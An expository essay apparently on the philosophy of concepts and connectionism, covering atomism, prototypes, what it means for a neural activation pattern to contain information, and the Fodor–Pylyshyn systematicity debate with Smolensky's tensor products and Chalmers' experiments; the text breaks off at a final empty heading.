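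### BIRD without parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected all three accounts. He defended conceptual atomism, the view that the concept a single word expresses normally has no structure. On this view, BIRD refers to birds because of a causal connection between birds and occurrences of BIRD in the mind, and its relations to other concepts do not help determine what it refers to. The belief that birds have feathers contains BIRD but is not part of that concept.

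One advantage of atomism is that it allows for ignorance and mistakes. People once thought smallpox was a divine punishment. We say they were wrong about smallpox, which makes sense only if they were thinking about the same disease as we are. Similarly, a child who believes birds have fur is wrong about birds, and so must already have the concept BIRD. If FEATHERS were essential to that concept, the child would be thinking about something else.

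Many people object that a concept without structure cannot explain anything, including why we recognise robins faster than penguins. Fodor answered that the explanation comes from information associated with the concept. He accepted that prototypes are real and affect how people perform in many experiments. But he thought the prototype of BIRD is associated with BIRD without being a constituent of it, just as a classical theorist thinks FRIEND is associated with BACHELOR without being a constituent of it.

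His main argument against identifying concepts with prototypes concerns how concepts combine. People can understand an unlimited number of new combinations, and the best explanation is that they work out the meaning of a combination from its parts. The typical pet is furry and affectionate, like a dog or a cat. The typical fish is grey, medium-sized and wild, like a trout. The typical pet fish is small and brightly coloured and lives in a bowl, and it is hard to see how anyone could work this out from the other two prototypes. Fodor and Ernest Lepore concluded that concepts combine and prototypes do not, so concepts cannot be prototypes. (As Laurence and Margolis note, the claims about what is typical are very plausible but do not come from an experiment.)

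Edward Smith and colleagues showed how some prototypes might combine. In their model, APPLE has attributes such as colour and shape, and each possible value of an attribute has a number of "votes". Adding RED moves all the colour votes to red and makes colour more important. The model's predictions for combinations such as "red vegetable" and "long vegetable" had an average correlation of 0.70 with people's ratings of typicality. But the model changes only one attribute at a time, so it cannot turn a prototype of FISH that resembles a trout into a prototype of PET FISH that resembles a goldfish. Smith and colleagues suggested that experience with actual pet fish might supply the other changes at a second stage. Fodor and Lepore replied that people would then have to learn the prototype for each combination separately, as they do with idioms.

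The main reply is a dual theory, on which a concept can be more than a prototype. On this theory, each concept has a core, which combines with other cores and determines what the concept refers to. Many concepts also have a prototype, which people use to identify things quickly. The cores of PET and FISH combine to mean something that is both a pet and a fish, and the prototype of PET FISH can come from visits to pet shops without changing that meaning. The reply works, but dual theorists still have to say what a core is. Margolis and Laurence point out that if cores are definitions, the problems of the classical theory return.

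The argument from combination is also a problem for Fodor's own account. The concept GRANDMOTHERS MOST OF WHOSE GRANDCHILDREN ARE MARRIED TO DENTISTS very probably has no causal connection of the required kind to the grandmothers in question. Fodor responded by limiting his causal theory to single-word concepts and letting longer ones get their meaning from their parts. Laurence and Margolis see no reason why a prototype theorist can't do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists four later replies to the argument from combination.

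The pet fish example therefore shows that a prototype can't be the whole of a concept, but not that FEATHERS has no place in BIRD. Laurence and Margolis prefer a dual theory, in which BIRD has an atomic core, which has no parts and refers to birds, and an attached prototype that includes FEATHERS. They are willing to count the prototype as part of the concept's structure because it explains so much about how people categorise. Fodor would have called the same prototype a set of beliefs, so he and Laurence and Margolis agree about what is in the mind but disagree about how much of it belongs to the concept.

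### Concepts that store information

The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes a similar division in his 2024 article on concepts for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. He reserves "concept" for the mental representation that refers to birds, and uses "conceptions" for the information that people draw on when they categorise birds and reason about them. He also writes that when people learn something new, such as that birds have feathers, "concepts store that information systematically". By itself this could suggest that the information is inside the concept, but under his definitions FEATHERS belongs to a conception of birds, and the concept gives access to it.

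Shea distinguishes two ways of storing information with a concept. The concept may give access to a further memory, for example that Paris is the capital of France, or it may dispose the thinker to make an inference, for example from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal". Quillian's tree stores facts in the first way, and Rumelhart's network stores them in a way closer to the second.

This comparison with the two networks goes beyond Shea's article, which does not discuss whether an activation pattern needs a separate part for each item of information. He mentions patterns of brain activity during conceptual thought only briefly. He also says that language models probably represent text in a "distributional" space, but "distributional" does not mean "distributed". It refers to statistics about which words tend to occur near one another, and a network could store these in either a local or a distributed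 code.

### Microfeatures and parts

Some connectionists thought that their networks had constituents. They described a concept as a pattern over microfeatures, which are simple properties that are each represented by one unit. If an active "has-a-handle" unit is part of the pattern for CUP, it seems natural to call HAS-A-HANDLE a constituent of CUP. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that this was a confusion.

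Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished being part of an expression from being related to it in meaning. The word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". The phrase "is an unmarried man" is not part of the phrase "is a bachelor", even if one defines the other. The two phrases are related because "unmarried man" applies to everyone "bachelor" applies to. This relation of meaning can hold even in a language where every word is a simple symbol without parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought CUP was related to "has-a-handle" in the same way, so analyzing CUP into microfeatures would not show that it has parts.

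Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that a relation of meaning between two things does not guarantee that one is part of the other. But in their comparison they treat CUP as if it were a word that exists in addition to its features, whereas in a microfeature network the pattern is the only representation of a cup. The activation of the handle unit is part of that pattern. It also has a meaning, since they describe microfeatures as "perfectly ordinary semantic features". The pattern for CUP therefore passes their test for constituent structure, which is that the parts of a meaningful thing are themselves meaningful. It also passes the containment test, as long as the network uses the handle unit for every cup. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that the microfeature proposal closely resembles one Fodor made with Jerrold Katz in 1963.

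A set of microfeatures has no order. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" differ only in the order of their words, so a set of active units cannot distinguish them without additional devices. This matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn's larger argument that anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other, but it matters much less for a concept like BIRD. An unordered set of meaningful parts is enough for a classical definition of BACHELOR, which needs only UNMARRIED and MAN together, and for a prototype, which needs only a list of weighted features.

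A trained hidden layer, by contrast, may have no unit for feathers. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a representation can be spread over many units and still have no meaningful parts, because the individual units need not represent anything. If this is true of the robin pattern, then ROBIN in Rumelhart's network is an atom in Fodor's sense, even though it is spread over eight units.

The robin pattern would be an unusual atom because its position among the other patterns affects what the network infers, whereas the word "robin" could be any other string of letters without affecting what people infer about robins. Rumelhart's network, for example, inferred that sparrows have feathers because the sparrow pattern was close to those of the robin and the canary. A theory that allows only arbitrary atoms and structures with meaningful parts has no obvious place for a pattern that is meaningful only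 as a whole but whose similarities to other patterns support the inferences that shared parts would support.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's test also does not specify what counts as a part of a pattern. In the earlier example with three hidden units, no single unit represented feathers, but the pattern determined the weighted sum that drove the "feathers" output, and that sum was high only for birds. The robin pattern contained a representation of feathers if a weighted sum like this can be a part, but not if only units or groups of units can be.

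The table applies each of these views to the question of whether a pattern can represent BIRD without containing FEATHERS. The question is trivial under a view that settles it before anyone examines a network, and substantive under a view on which the answer depends on how the network works.

| View | Place of FEATHERS | Can a pattern represent BIRD without containing FEATHERS? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
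| Classical theory with containment | Outside the definition, since plucked birds are birds | Yes, though it must contain every feature that is in the definition | Trivial |
| Classical theory with inference | Outside the definition | Yes, and it need not contain the defining features either | Trivial |
| Prototype as a contained list | An entry in the list | No | Trivial |
| Prototype as the centre of a cluster | A property typical of the members | Depends on whether the pattern has a part that stands for feathers | Substantive |
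| Theory-theory | Linked to BIRD by a mental theory | Yes | Trivial |
| Atomism | In a belief about birds | Yes | Trivial |
| Atomic core with a prototype attached | In the prototype | Yes for the core; for the prototype, depends on its form | Substantive for the prototype |
| Concept with stored conceptions | In a conception | Yes for the concept; for the conception, depends on how the network stores it | Substantive for the conception |
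| Constituents as meaningful parts of a pattern | A constituent if some part of the pattern stands for feathers | Depends on what the parts are and what they stand for | Substantive |

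## What it means for a pattern to contain information

On several of these views, whether a pattern can represent BIRD without containing FEATHERS depends on what counts as a part of the pattern. "Contain" also has looser uses that do not involve parts. For example, a fingerprint on a glass contains information about who held the glass, although no part of the fingerprint is a name.

For a network, we can define the main uses of "contain" exactly. Let h(x) be the activation pattern for item x, a list of n activations h₁(x) to hₙ(x), and let F(x) be 1 if x has feathers and 0 if it does not. The claim that the patterns contain "has feathers" could then mean any of five things.

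| Source of the property | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A unit | One unit is more active for feathered items than for all others | For some unit i and threshold t, hᵢ(x) > t exactly when F(x) = 1 |
| A direction | A weighted sum of the activations is high only for feathered items | For some weights w and threshold t, w₁h₁(x) + … + wₙhₙ(x) > t exactly when F(x) = 1 |
| Some function | Some calculation, however complicated, turns each pattern into the right answer | For some function g, g(h(x)) = F(x) |
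| The network's own readout | The network's later weights W turn each pattern into the right answer when someone asks question q | N(h(x), q; W) = F(x) |
| Inference | The property follows from what the pattern represents, M, and other things the system represents, K | M and K together imply F(x) = 1 |

If one unit tracks a property, the property also lies along a direction, the one that gives that unit a weight of 1 and every other unit a weight of 0. A weighted sum with a threshold is also one kind of function. The first three rows are therefore ordered from strictest to loosest.

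Readout by the network itself is harder to place in this order. It is at least as demanding as the condition that some function can recover feathers from the pattern, because the later weights compute such a function. But people who appeal to the readout usually mean to claim less about the pattern. They place the fact about feathers in the weights and say the pattern triggers it. Inference is looser still, because the system never has to carry it out. In this sense, the axioms of geometry contain Pythagoras's theorem even for a student who could not prove it.

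### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two statements is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose that a layer has two units, each either on (1) or off (0), and that a property belongs to the items for which exactly one unit is on. The calculation

h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂

gives 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (1, 1), so a function of the pattern yields the property.

No direction separates the robin and the canary from the salmon and the oak. These are the four patterns from the earlier example, in which no weighted sum could separate the two pairs.

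Only the product h₁h₂ keeps the property from being a weighted sum of the activations. If the layer had another unit, h₃, that was on exactly when the first two were both on, the property would equal the weighted sum h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ and would lie along a direction. The extra unit would add no information, because the other two activations determine its own. Whether a property has a direction therefore depends on the format of the information as well as its presence.

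### Explicit, implicit and tacit information

Philosophers had to draw similar distinctions for ordinary computer programs. Cummins's *Inexplicit Information* (1986) quotes Daniel Dennett's account of a chess program designer who criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the rival program did not construct any representation that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

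"Styles of Mental Representation" (Dennett, 1982), as described in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016), distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representations. An explicit representation is a physical object in the system, such as a stored sentence, that has a meaning under some scheme of interpretation and that the system can use. An implicit representation is whatever the explicit ones logically imply. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett's example of a tacit representation is a pocket calculator, which outputs 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up a rule because its engineers built the circuits to behave as arithmetic requires.

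Dennett's implicit representation corresponds to inference in the table, and his tacit representation corresponds to the network's own readout. Rogers and McClelland used "implicit" differently in their remark about Socrates, and their sense is closer to Dennett's calculator. Rumelhart's network also resembles the calculator, because it answers "feathers" without using a stored sentence about birds.

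Spitzer argues that tacit representations are genuine representations, using two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A state represents something only if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because that is not smoke's function. The calculator's circuits meet both conditions by design, and Dretske also allows learning to confer a function, so trained weights could qualify. But on this account, the circuits represent how to do arithmetic, whether the user has typed 2 + 2 or 3 + 5. The argument thus supports locating knowledge about feathers in the weights, but gives no reason to locate it in the robin pattern.

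Cummins asked what could make the designer's remark true if the chess program never represents early queen moves as a goal. The information might lie in the order of the program's operations. A program for diagnosing faulty circuits may check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Its state when it reaches the capacitors therefore carries the information that the power supply is fine, even if its memory holds no record of this. Similarly, a chess program might evaluate moves by its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are harder to make in the opening, it will turn to the queen too early.

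The information might also lie partly outside the program. Cummins imagines directions to his house that list only turns and landmarks. Nobody could work out where he lives without following them, either on the ground or on a detailed map. Similarly, a chess program may have weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents regularly exploit to draw out its queen. Someone with a complete record of the program but no knowledge of its opponents could not tell that its queen regularly gets drawn out. This case meets none of the five conditions in the table, which all require the information to be inside the system.

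The program might instead contain the instruction to move the queen early. Cummins distinguishes executing a rule from representing it. A rubber band stretches when pulled, but it does not represent a rule about stretching. A program that only executes the instruction does not believe that it should move its queen early, because it cannot use the rule as a premise or weigh evidence for it.

Rumelhart's network is most like this last program. Its weights take it from "robin has" to "feathers", but it can't use "birds have feathers" as a premise. Cummins thought such differences affect what a system knows, not only how it stores that knowledge. For example, an expert repairer follows the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". A novice who knows only that unplugged appliances don't start has to infer what to do, so they work more slowly and make different mistakes.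 By the same reasoning, Rumelhart's network and Quillian's tree could give identical answers about robins without having the same knowledge.

### Structure or access

These distinctions leave open what makes a representation explicit. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) compares two traditions. Jerry Fodor thought information is explicit when the intrinsic form of a symbol encodes it, as the form of a written word does, regardless of how easily the system can access it. David Kirsh, in "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990), thought the printed word had misled people about explicitness. A printed word has a definite place on the page and a definite meaning, which it keeps when moved and which a reader grasps at once. For Kirsh, this ease of access mattered most, and explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed".

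One of Kirsh's conditions for explicit information is that the system can read the symbol in constant time. The numeral "7" and the expression "the cube root of 343" both refer to seven, but most readers have to calculate before they can use the second. Andy Clark added that explicit information should be available for many different purposes. Rumelhart and Donald Norman had similarly treated a representation as a structure together with the processes that interpret it, in a 1980s survey of work on memory. A structure that seems to contain little information may therefore be part of a rich representation if the processes supply the rest.

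Steiner objects to defining explicitness by access, because access is something the system can do, and explicitness should be a property of whatever carries the information. The definition also excludes information that affects behavior but that only one specialised part of the mind can use, such as part of the visual system. And it obscures the difference between what the system could retrieve and what is active in it now. Any fact stored in a network's weights would count as explicit if the network could easily use it, even while the network was using none of those facts.

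Steiner's definition requires a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying one particular content. The structure may be a pattern of neurons that also belong to other patterns, but the whole pattern cannot carry a second content at the same time. By this standard, the robin pattern does not explicitly represent feathers, because the same eight activations also lead to "wings" and "fly". Steiner accepts that information stored in this overlapping way can still have effects. But he distinguishes patterns by which units are active, and two directions can differ while using the same units. In the three-unit example, "animal" and "feathers" depended on different weighted sums of one pattern. Someone who counts a weighted sum as a distinct structure could accept most of Steiner's definition and still conclude that the pattern represents both.

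### Why "decodable" is too weak

If every item has its own pattern, a table can assign a yes or no to each pattern. Such a table is a function, so under the condition that requires only some function, the patterns contain every possible yes-or-no property of the items. Rumelhart's eight items have 2⁸ = 256 such properties. One of them is "has a name with five letters", which is true of the robin and the daisy. The patterns contain this property under that condition, although the network never received any information about spelling.

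In such a case the pattern only identifies the item, as a catalogue number would, and the table supplies everything else. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that if a representation had parts whenever the right decoder could extract them, then a code that gave each input its own arbitrary pattern would also have parts.

The claim that a function exists still holds when a new item is added, because there is always a longer table that includes it. Any table a researcher has actually written will lack entries for new items, but this is an objection to a stronger claim, that a function chosen on some items also gives the right answer for others, which can turn out to be false.

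### Cheap, linear or used

One way to strengthen "decodable" is to count only information that is easy to extract, as Kirsh's view suggests. This works well for exclusive-or, which takes one more multiplication than a weighted sum and so is only slightly less explicit. It works less well for spelling, because a table with eight entries is easy to use too. The difference between a table and a weighted sum appears only with many items. For a million items in a layer of eight units, a table needs a million entries, while a weighted sum still needs only eight weights and a threshold. How easy the information is to extract also depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the cubes sees at once that the cube root of 343 is 7. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a middle position between Kirsh and Fodor, keeping a requirement on structure while treating explicitness as a matter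 of degree.

Requiring information to be linearly decodable assumes that the reader is a single unit in the next layer. This requirement is too strict for a network with several layers ahead, which can compute an exclusive-or and then use the result. It can also be far too weak. Before any training, the item units of Rumelhart's network already have a direction for feathers, because the sum of the robin and canary units is 1 for the two birds and 0 for everything else. The sum of the robin and daisy units likewise identifies the items whose names have five letters.

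How generous linearity is depends on the number of items. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 how many ways of dividing N points into two groups a flat boundary can achieve, provided that the points have no special alignment. In d dimensions the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With eight units and eight or nine items, this covers every possible division. With 18 items it covers half of them, and with 100 items about three in every ten billion billion. A direction for feathers among 100 varied items would therefore be very unlikely to exist by accident.

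A different restriction is that the network must use the information. Lampinen and colleagues follow neuroscientists who treat activity as a representation if an observer can reliably decode the content from it and if changing the activity changes the system's behavior in the way one would expect from the content. This rules out spelling, since none of the network's outputs depends on the length of a name.

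Even so, the input units of the trained network pass this test for feathers. With "has" switched on, replacing the salmon input with the robin input turns "feathers" on, and an observer can decode feathers by adding two of the inputs. Few people would conclude that the robin input contains "has feathers", because that input is an arbitrary label for an item.

A direction chosen using some items can also classify other items correctly in the hidden layer, but not in the inputs. Suppose a researcher picks the weights using every item except the canary. In the inputs, the other seven items give no information about what weight the canary unit should have. In the trained hidden layer, the canary's pattern is close to the robin's, so a direction that separates the robin from the six items without feathers will probably put the canary on the robin's side. This result depends on how training has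 arranged the patterns, not just on their being distinct, so it is better evidence about the hidden layer than decoding or use alone.

Requiring that information be used can also exclude too much. When Rogers and McClelland added an output for the made-up property "queem", the existing patterns determined which items would share it. The similarities that guided this generalisation were present before the output was added, although nothing yet used them for that purpose.

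### Information that is present but hard to see

A network can also use two properties equally well while making one much more prominent than the other. Lampinen and colleagues discuss experiments that three of them published in 2024. The three trained a small layered network to report two independent properties of a list of binary inputs. One was easy because it could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network reported both without error on inputs held back from training. The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, where both properties must have a direction.

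The easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer's activations across inputs, while the hard one explained only around 5 per cent. Most units responded to the easy property. Even units that carried information about the hard property tended to vary more with the easy one.

None of the five conditions requires a property to produce much variance. If a property has two values and shifts a pattern along one direction, the variance it produces grows with the square of the distance between the two positions. A property with a tenth of the variance therefore has positions about 3.2 times closer together, and the network can answer just as reliably by using output weights about 3.2 times larger. But a researcher who plots the directions of greatest variance, as in principal component analysis, will see two clear clusters for the easy property and little sign of the hard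 one.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, because networks tend to learn simple properties first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part comes from the number of ways to compute a nonlinear property. To compute exclusive-or, for example, a network can use one hidden unit for "either input is on" and another for "both are on", and subtract the second from the first. It can also use one for "only the first is on" and another for "only the second is on", and add the two.

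| Inputs | Units for "either" and "both" | Units for "only first" and "only second" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both solutions give the right answer for all four inputs. But the "either" and "both" units have the same pattern for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the other solution has the same pattern for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each discards a difference that the other keeps, so no function can convert one solution's patterns into the other's without errors. A large network can mix several such solutions, which spreads the hard property over more dimensions and leaves less variance in each.

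This makes the similarity of two networks' patterns an unreliable guide to whether they compute the same things. In the experiments, a network trained on both properties had patterns much like those of a network trained only on the easy property, and very unlike those of a network trained only on the hard property. Some networks trained on the same set of hard properties resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy properties.

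Intervening on the network confirms that a known property matters, but it doesn't reveal properties the researcher has missed. Ignoring variance and giving every dimension equal importance doesn't solve the problem either, because at most two dimensions of this network's last hidden layer can affect the outputs, so the method would mostly pick up noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting with a list of everything the system can do, then checking whether the known representations account for it. This is simple for a network with two outputs but much harder for a brain.

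### Computing on encrypted contents

In the extreme case, a system computes correctly with information that an observer can't read at all. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible by letting a computer work on encrypted messages without decrypting them. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 3 becomes 27 and 5 becomes 26. A computer that has only these codes can multiply them and keep the remainder, which is 9. Raising 9 to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder decrypts it to 15, the product of 3 and 5.

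Anyone could break a cipher this small, and it handles only multiplication. Practical schemes use enormous numbers, and some allow any combination of additions and multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a version for addition, whose central property is

Dec(Add(Enc(a), Enc(b))) = a + b

where Enc encrypts, Dec decrypts and Add combines two codes. After each operation the computer adds a newly encrypted zero, which changes the code without changing its content. The same content can therefore appear as a different code each time, and the distances between codes do not show which contents are alike.

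Spelling was easy to decode from the robin pattern, but the network did not use it. In the encrypted computation, the result depends on the contents at every step, but an observer cannot feasibly decode them without the key. Decryption is a function that recovers the contents, so the encrypted codes, like the arbitrary tables, are "decodable by some function". The computer does not have the key either, so the contents are as inaccessible to it as they are to the observer, and by Kirsh's standard they are not explicit for either.

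Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute with features without representing them in any straightforward format. They do not suggest that trained networks encrypt anything, and they note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. The need to compute quickly may help push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. An ordinary network must also give its answers in plain form, so a property it reports correctly must have a direction by the last hidden layer, whatever the earlier layers do.

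## Patterns that encode sentences without containing their words

Sentences are the clearest test of whether a pattern can represent something complex without having parts that represent its constituents. Everyone agrees on the constituents of "John loves Mary", so we can say exactly what it would mean for a pattern to encode the sentence without containing anything that stands for John. Philosophers and modellers have debated such patterns since 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn used sentences to argue that thought requires representations with parts.

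### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can say in their native language that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. Memorising a phrase book is different, because a person can learn any entry without learning the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity has five premises.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for countless other pairs of thoughts.
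2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. To think a thought, a person must have a mental representation with that content.
4. The only good explanation is that the two representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part contributes the same meaning to both.
5. Representations in a connectionist network do not have such parts. They only excite or inhibit one another.

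They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, although a network might implement a system of structured symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the first premise to animals. They were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. Some philosophers think the premise is true by definition, because we would not credit anyone with one of the thoughts unless they could also have the other. Lormand (1991) argued in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* that even then, a theory would have to explain why people regularly have real thoughts rather than states that resemble thoughts but lack systematic partners.

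The fourth premise rules out the easy solution of giving a network one unit for John as lover and another for John as loved. Such a network could tell the two sentences apart, but the two units would be no more related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle", so a network could have one without the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the fifth premise with a small local network, in which a unit for "A and B" excites a unit for "A". The first unit does not contain the second, whereas on the tape of a classical computer the expression "A&B" literally contains "A". They added that the same would hold if each unit were a pattern over many units. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that this argument would also apply to a network wired to imitate a classical computer, whose representations do have the required parts. We could limit the fifth premise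 to networks that don't imitate a classical computer, but the argument then rests on the fourth premise, that nothing except shared parts could explain systematicity. Chalmers thought this premise assumed what Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to prove.

### Two ways to build a whole from its parts

The fourth premise looks compelling partly because nearly all the notations we use are concatenative. In a concatenative notation, every instance of a complex expression literally contains an instance of each constituent, so anyone who writes "(P&Q)" has also written "P". Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, pointed out an alternative, functional composition, which requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its constituents and for getting the constituents back.

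Van Gelder's example was the numbering scheme that the logician Kurt Gödel devised for formulas. Suppose that "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5. To encode "not P", we raise the first prime number to the power 3, raise the second to the power 5, and multiply:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

To decode 1944, we count how many times it can be divided by 2 and then by 3, which gives back 3 and 5. The code also preserves order, since the same symbols in reverse order would give 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. Yet no part of the written numeral 1944 is a 3 or a 5. Van Gelder noted that every written 5 has a flat top and that nothing in 1944 does. He summed up the connectionist position with the slogan "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

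The example works because van Gelder judges the numeral by its shape, and finding the 5 from that shape requires arithmetic. Every unit in a network already does arithmetic, so if a weighted sum can recover a constituent, the next layer can respond to that constituent in a single step. It is therefore much harder to distinguish parts that are present from parts that are only recoverable in activation patterns than in written numerals.

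### Coffee and tensor products

Paul Smolensky did more than any other connectionist to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he held that a network's variables stand for features finer than everyday concepts. His best-known example is a cup of coffee. The pattern for "cup with coffee" has active units for an upright container, a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" leaves the hot liquid, the burnt smell and the brown liquid touching porcelain, and these make up the network's representation of coffee. But if we start with a can of coffee and subtract the can, we get something more like dry granules. The network's patterns for coffee in different contexts are therefore similar but not identical.

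This example conflicts with the second half of the fourth premise, because coffee does not contribute exactly the same thing to every whole. The units for coffee are among the active units in "cup with coffee", so the example does not show a whole without parts. Lormand also argued that the representations in this example have syntactic parts.

Smolensky's other proposal is a better candidate. A sentence assigns people to roles, such as lover and loved, and a network needs to record who has which role. Adding patterns together does not record this. Suppose that John and the lover role both have the pattern (0.6, 0.8), and that Mary and the loved role both have the pattern (0.8, −0.6). Adding all four gives (2.8, 0.4) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

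Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, multiplied the patterns instead. The tensor product of two patterns consists of every product of an element of the first and an element of the second. With two elements in each, this takes four units. For John as lover the products are

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

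and for Mary as loved they are 0.64, −0.48, −0.48 and 0.36. The network represents the sentence by adding the two lists, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. (The verb is left out to keep the example small.)

No unit in this pattern stands for John or for Mary. The first unit gets 0.36 from John and 0.64 from Mary. The second gets 0.48 from one and −0.48 from the other, so it is 0 although both affected it. We can still recover the person in each role. We write the pattern's four numbers as a square with two rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), multiply each row by the pattern for a role, element by element, and add up the products within each row. Each row's sum is one element of the pattern for the person in that role.

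| Sentence | Four units | Read with "lover" | Read with "loved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8), John | (0.8, −0.6), Mary |
| Mary loves John | 0.96, 0.28, 0.28, −0.96 | (0.8, −0.6), Mary | (0.6, 0.8), John |

The recovery is exact because the two roles are at right angles. Multiplying them element by element and adding the results gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. With only two elements, a third role cannot be at right angles to both. If we added Sue as a witness, with the role pattern (1, 0), reading with "lover" would return John's pattern plus 0.6 times Sue's. Smolensky showed that recovery is exact as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity, and that accuracy declines gradually beyond that.

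The tensor product gives opponents of the fourth premise a possible explanation of systematicity. John contributes 0.36, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64 as lover but 0.48, −0.36, 0.64 and −0.48 as loved, so the patterns for the two sentences have no part for John in common. But both patterns are built from the same vectors by the same rule, so a network that can build the first this way has what it needs to build the second.

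The method also shows that the two kinds of composition may differ very little. In a tensor product, whether a person has units of their own depends on whether the roles line up with the units. Smolensky noted in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) that tensor products include local codes as special cases. If we change the roles in the example to (1, 0) and (0, 1), "John loves Mary" becomes 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6. The first and third units now hold John's pattern and the second and fourth hold Mary's, so this version is concatenative. Rotating the axes turns one version into the other, and a later layer that computes weighted sums can use either equally well.

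### Whether recoverable constituents can have effects

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991), Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that tensor products do not solve the problem. In a classical system, a constituent is present whenever the whole is, so it can affect what happens next. Because the network has only the four activations, they argued, the constituents of a tensor product are not present in this way and cannot cause anything.

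Suppose that a unit in the next layer receives the four activations in the example with the weights 0.36, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64. Its total is 1 for "John loves Mary" and 0 for "Mary loves John", so it detects that John is the lover. Fodor and McLaughlin are right that only the four activations act on this unit, but the activations act through their weighted sum, which is not a property of any one of them. That sum is 1 rather than 0 because of what John contributed to the pattern as lover.

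A stronger version of the objection is that two other people with the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), in two other roles with those same patterns, would also produce the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1. The four numbers alone therefore don't determine whether John and Mary or the other two people are the constituents. The weights of the next layer do favour one analysis, because they respond to John as lover. As with feathers in the three-unit network, the pattern has a definite constituent only in relation to a readout.

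A further worry is that a network might have to unpack its patterns before it could do anything useful with them, which would make it a classical symbol system with an unusual method of storage. Chalmers tested this with a recursive auto-associative memory, a kind of network invented by Jordan Pollack. His version has 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units, and it learns to reproduce three input patterns of 13 units each as output. Because everything has to pass through the hidden layer, the 13 hidden activations become a compressed code for all three patterns. The first half of the network packs the three patterns into one, and the second half unpacks them.

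The compressed code is the same size as each pattern that went into it, so the network can use it as an input. To encode "Michael is loved by John", the network first packs "is loved" and "by John" separately, with a filler for each empty place, and then packs the two results together with "Michael". The final code still has 13 activations. A tensor product with three branches would need 39 units (13 × 3) for one level of structure and 117 (13 × 3 × 3) for two. Van Gelder cited Pollack's codes as an example of purely functional composition, since the network can recover the elements in order but careful analysis reveals no instance of any of them in the patterns.

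In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), Chalmers combined five names and five verbs into 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts. He first trained the packing network on all 250. He then trained a second network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive counterpart. He trained this second network on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the codes for the other 50 active sentences. The packing network decoded all 50 outputs as the correct passives. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, was also 100 per cent accurate.

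The second network never received the separate words, so it could not have looked up "John" and moved it. It also got the untrained sentences right, which a table of memorised pairs could not do. This is strong evidence that a network can use structure that is only functionally present. However, the packing network had already seen the 50 test sentences, so they were new only to the second network. The design rules out a separate unpacking stage, which a classical program would need, but the second network's hidden layer could still have computed something equivalent to the words.

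### Explaining systematicity or only allowing it

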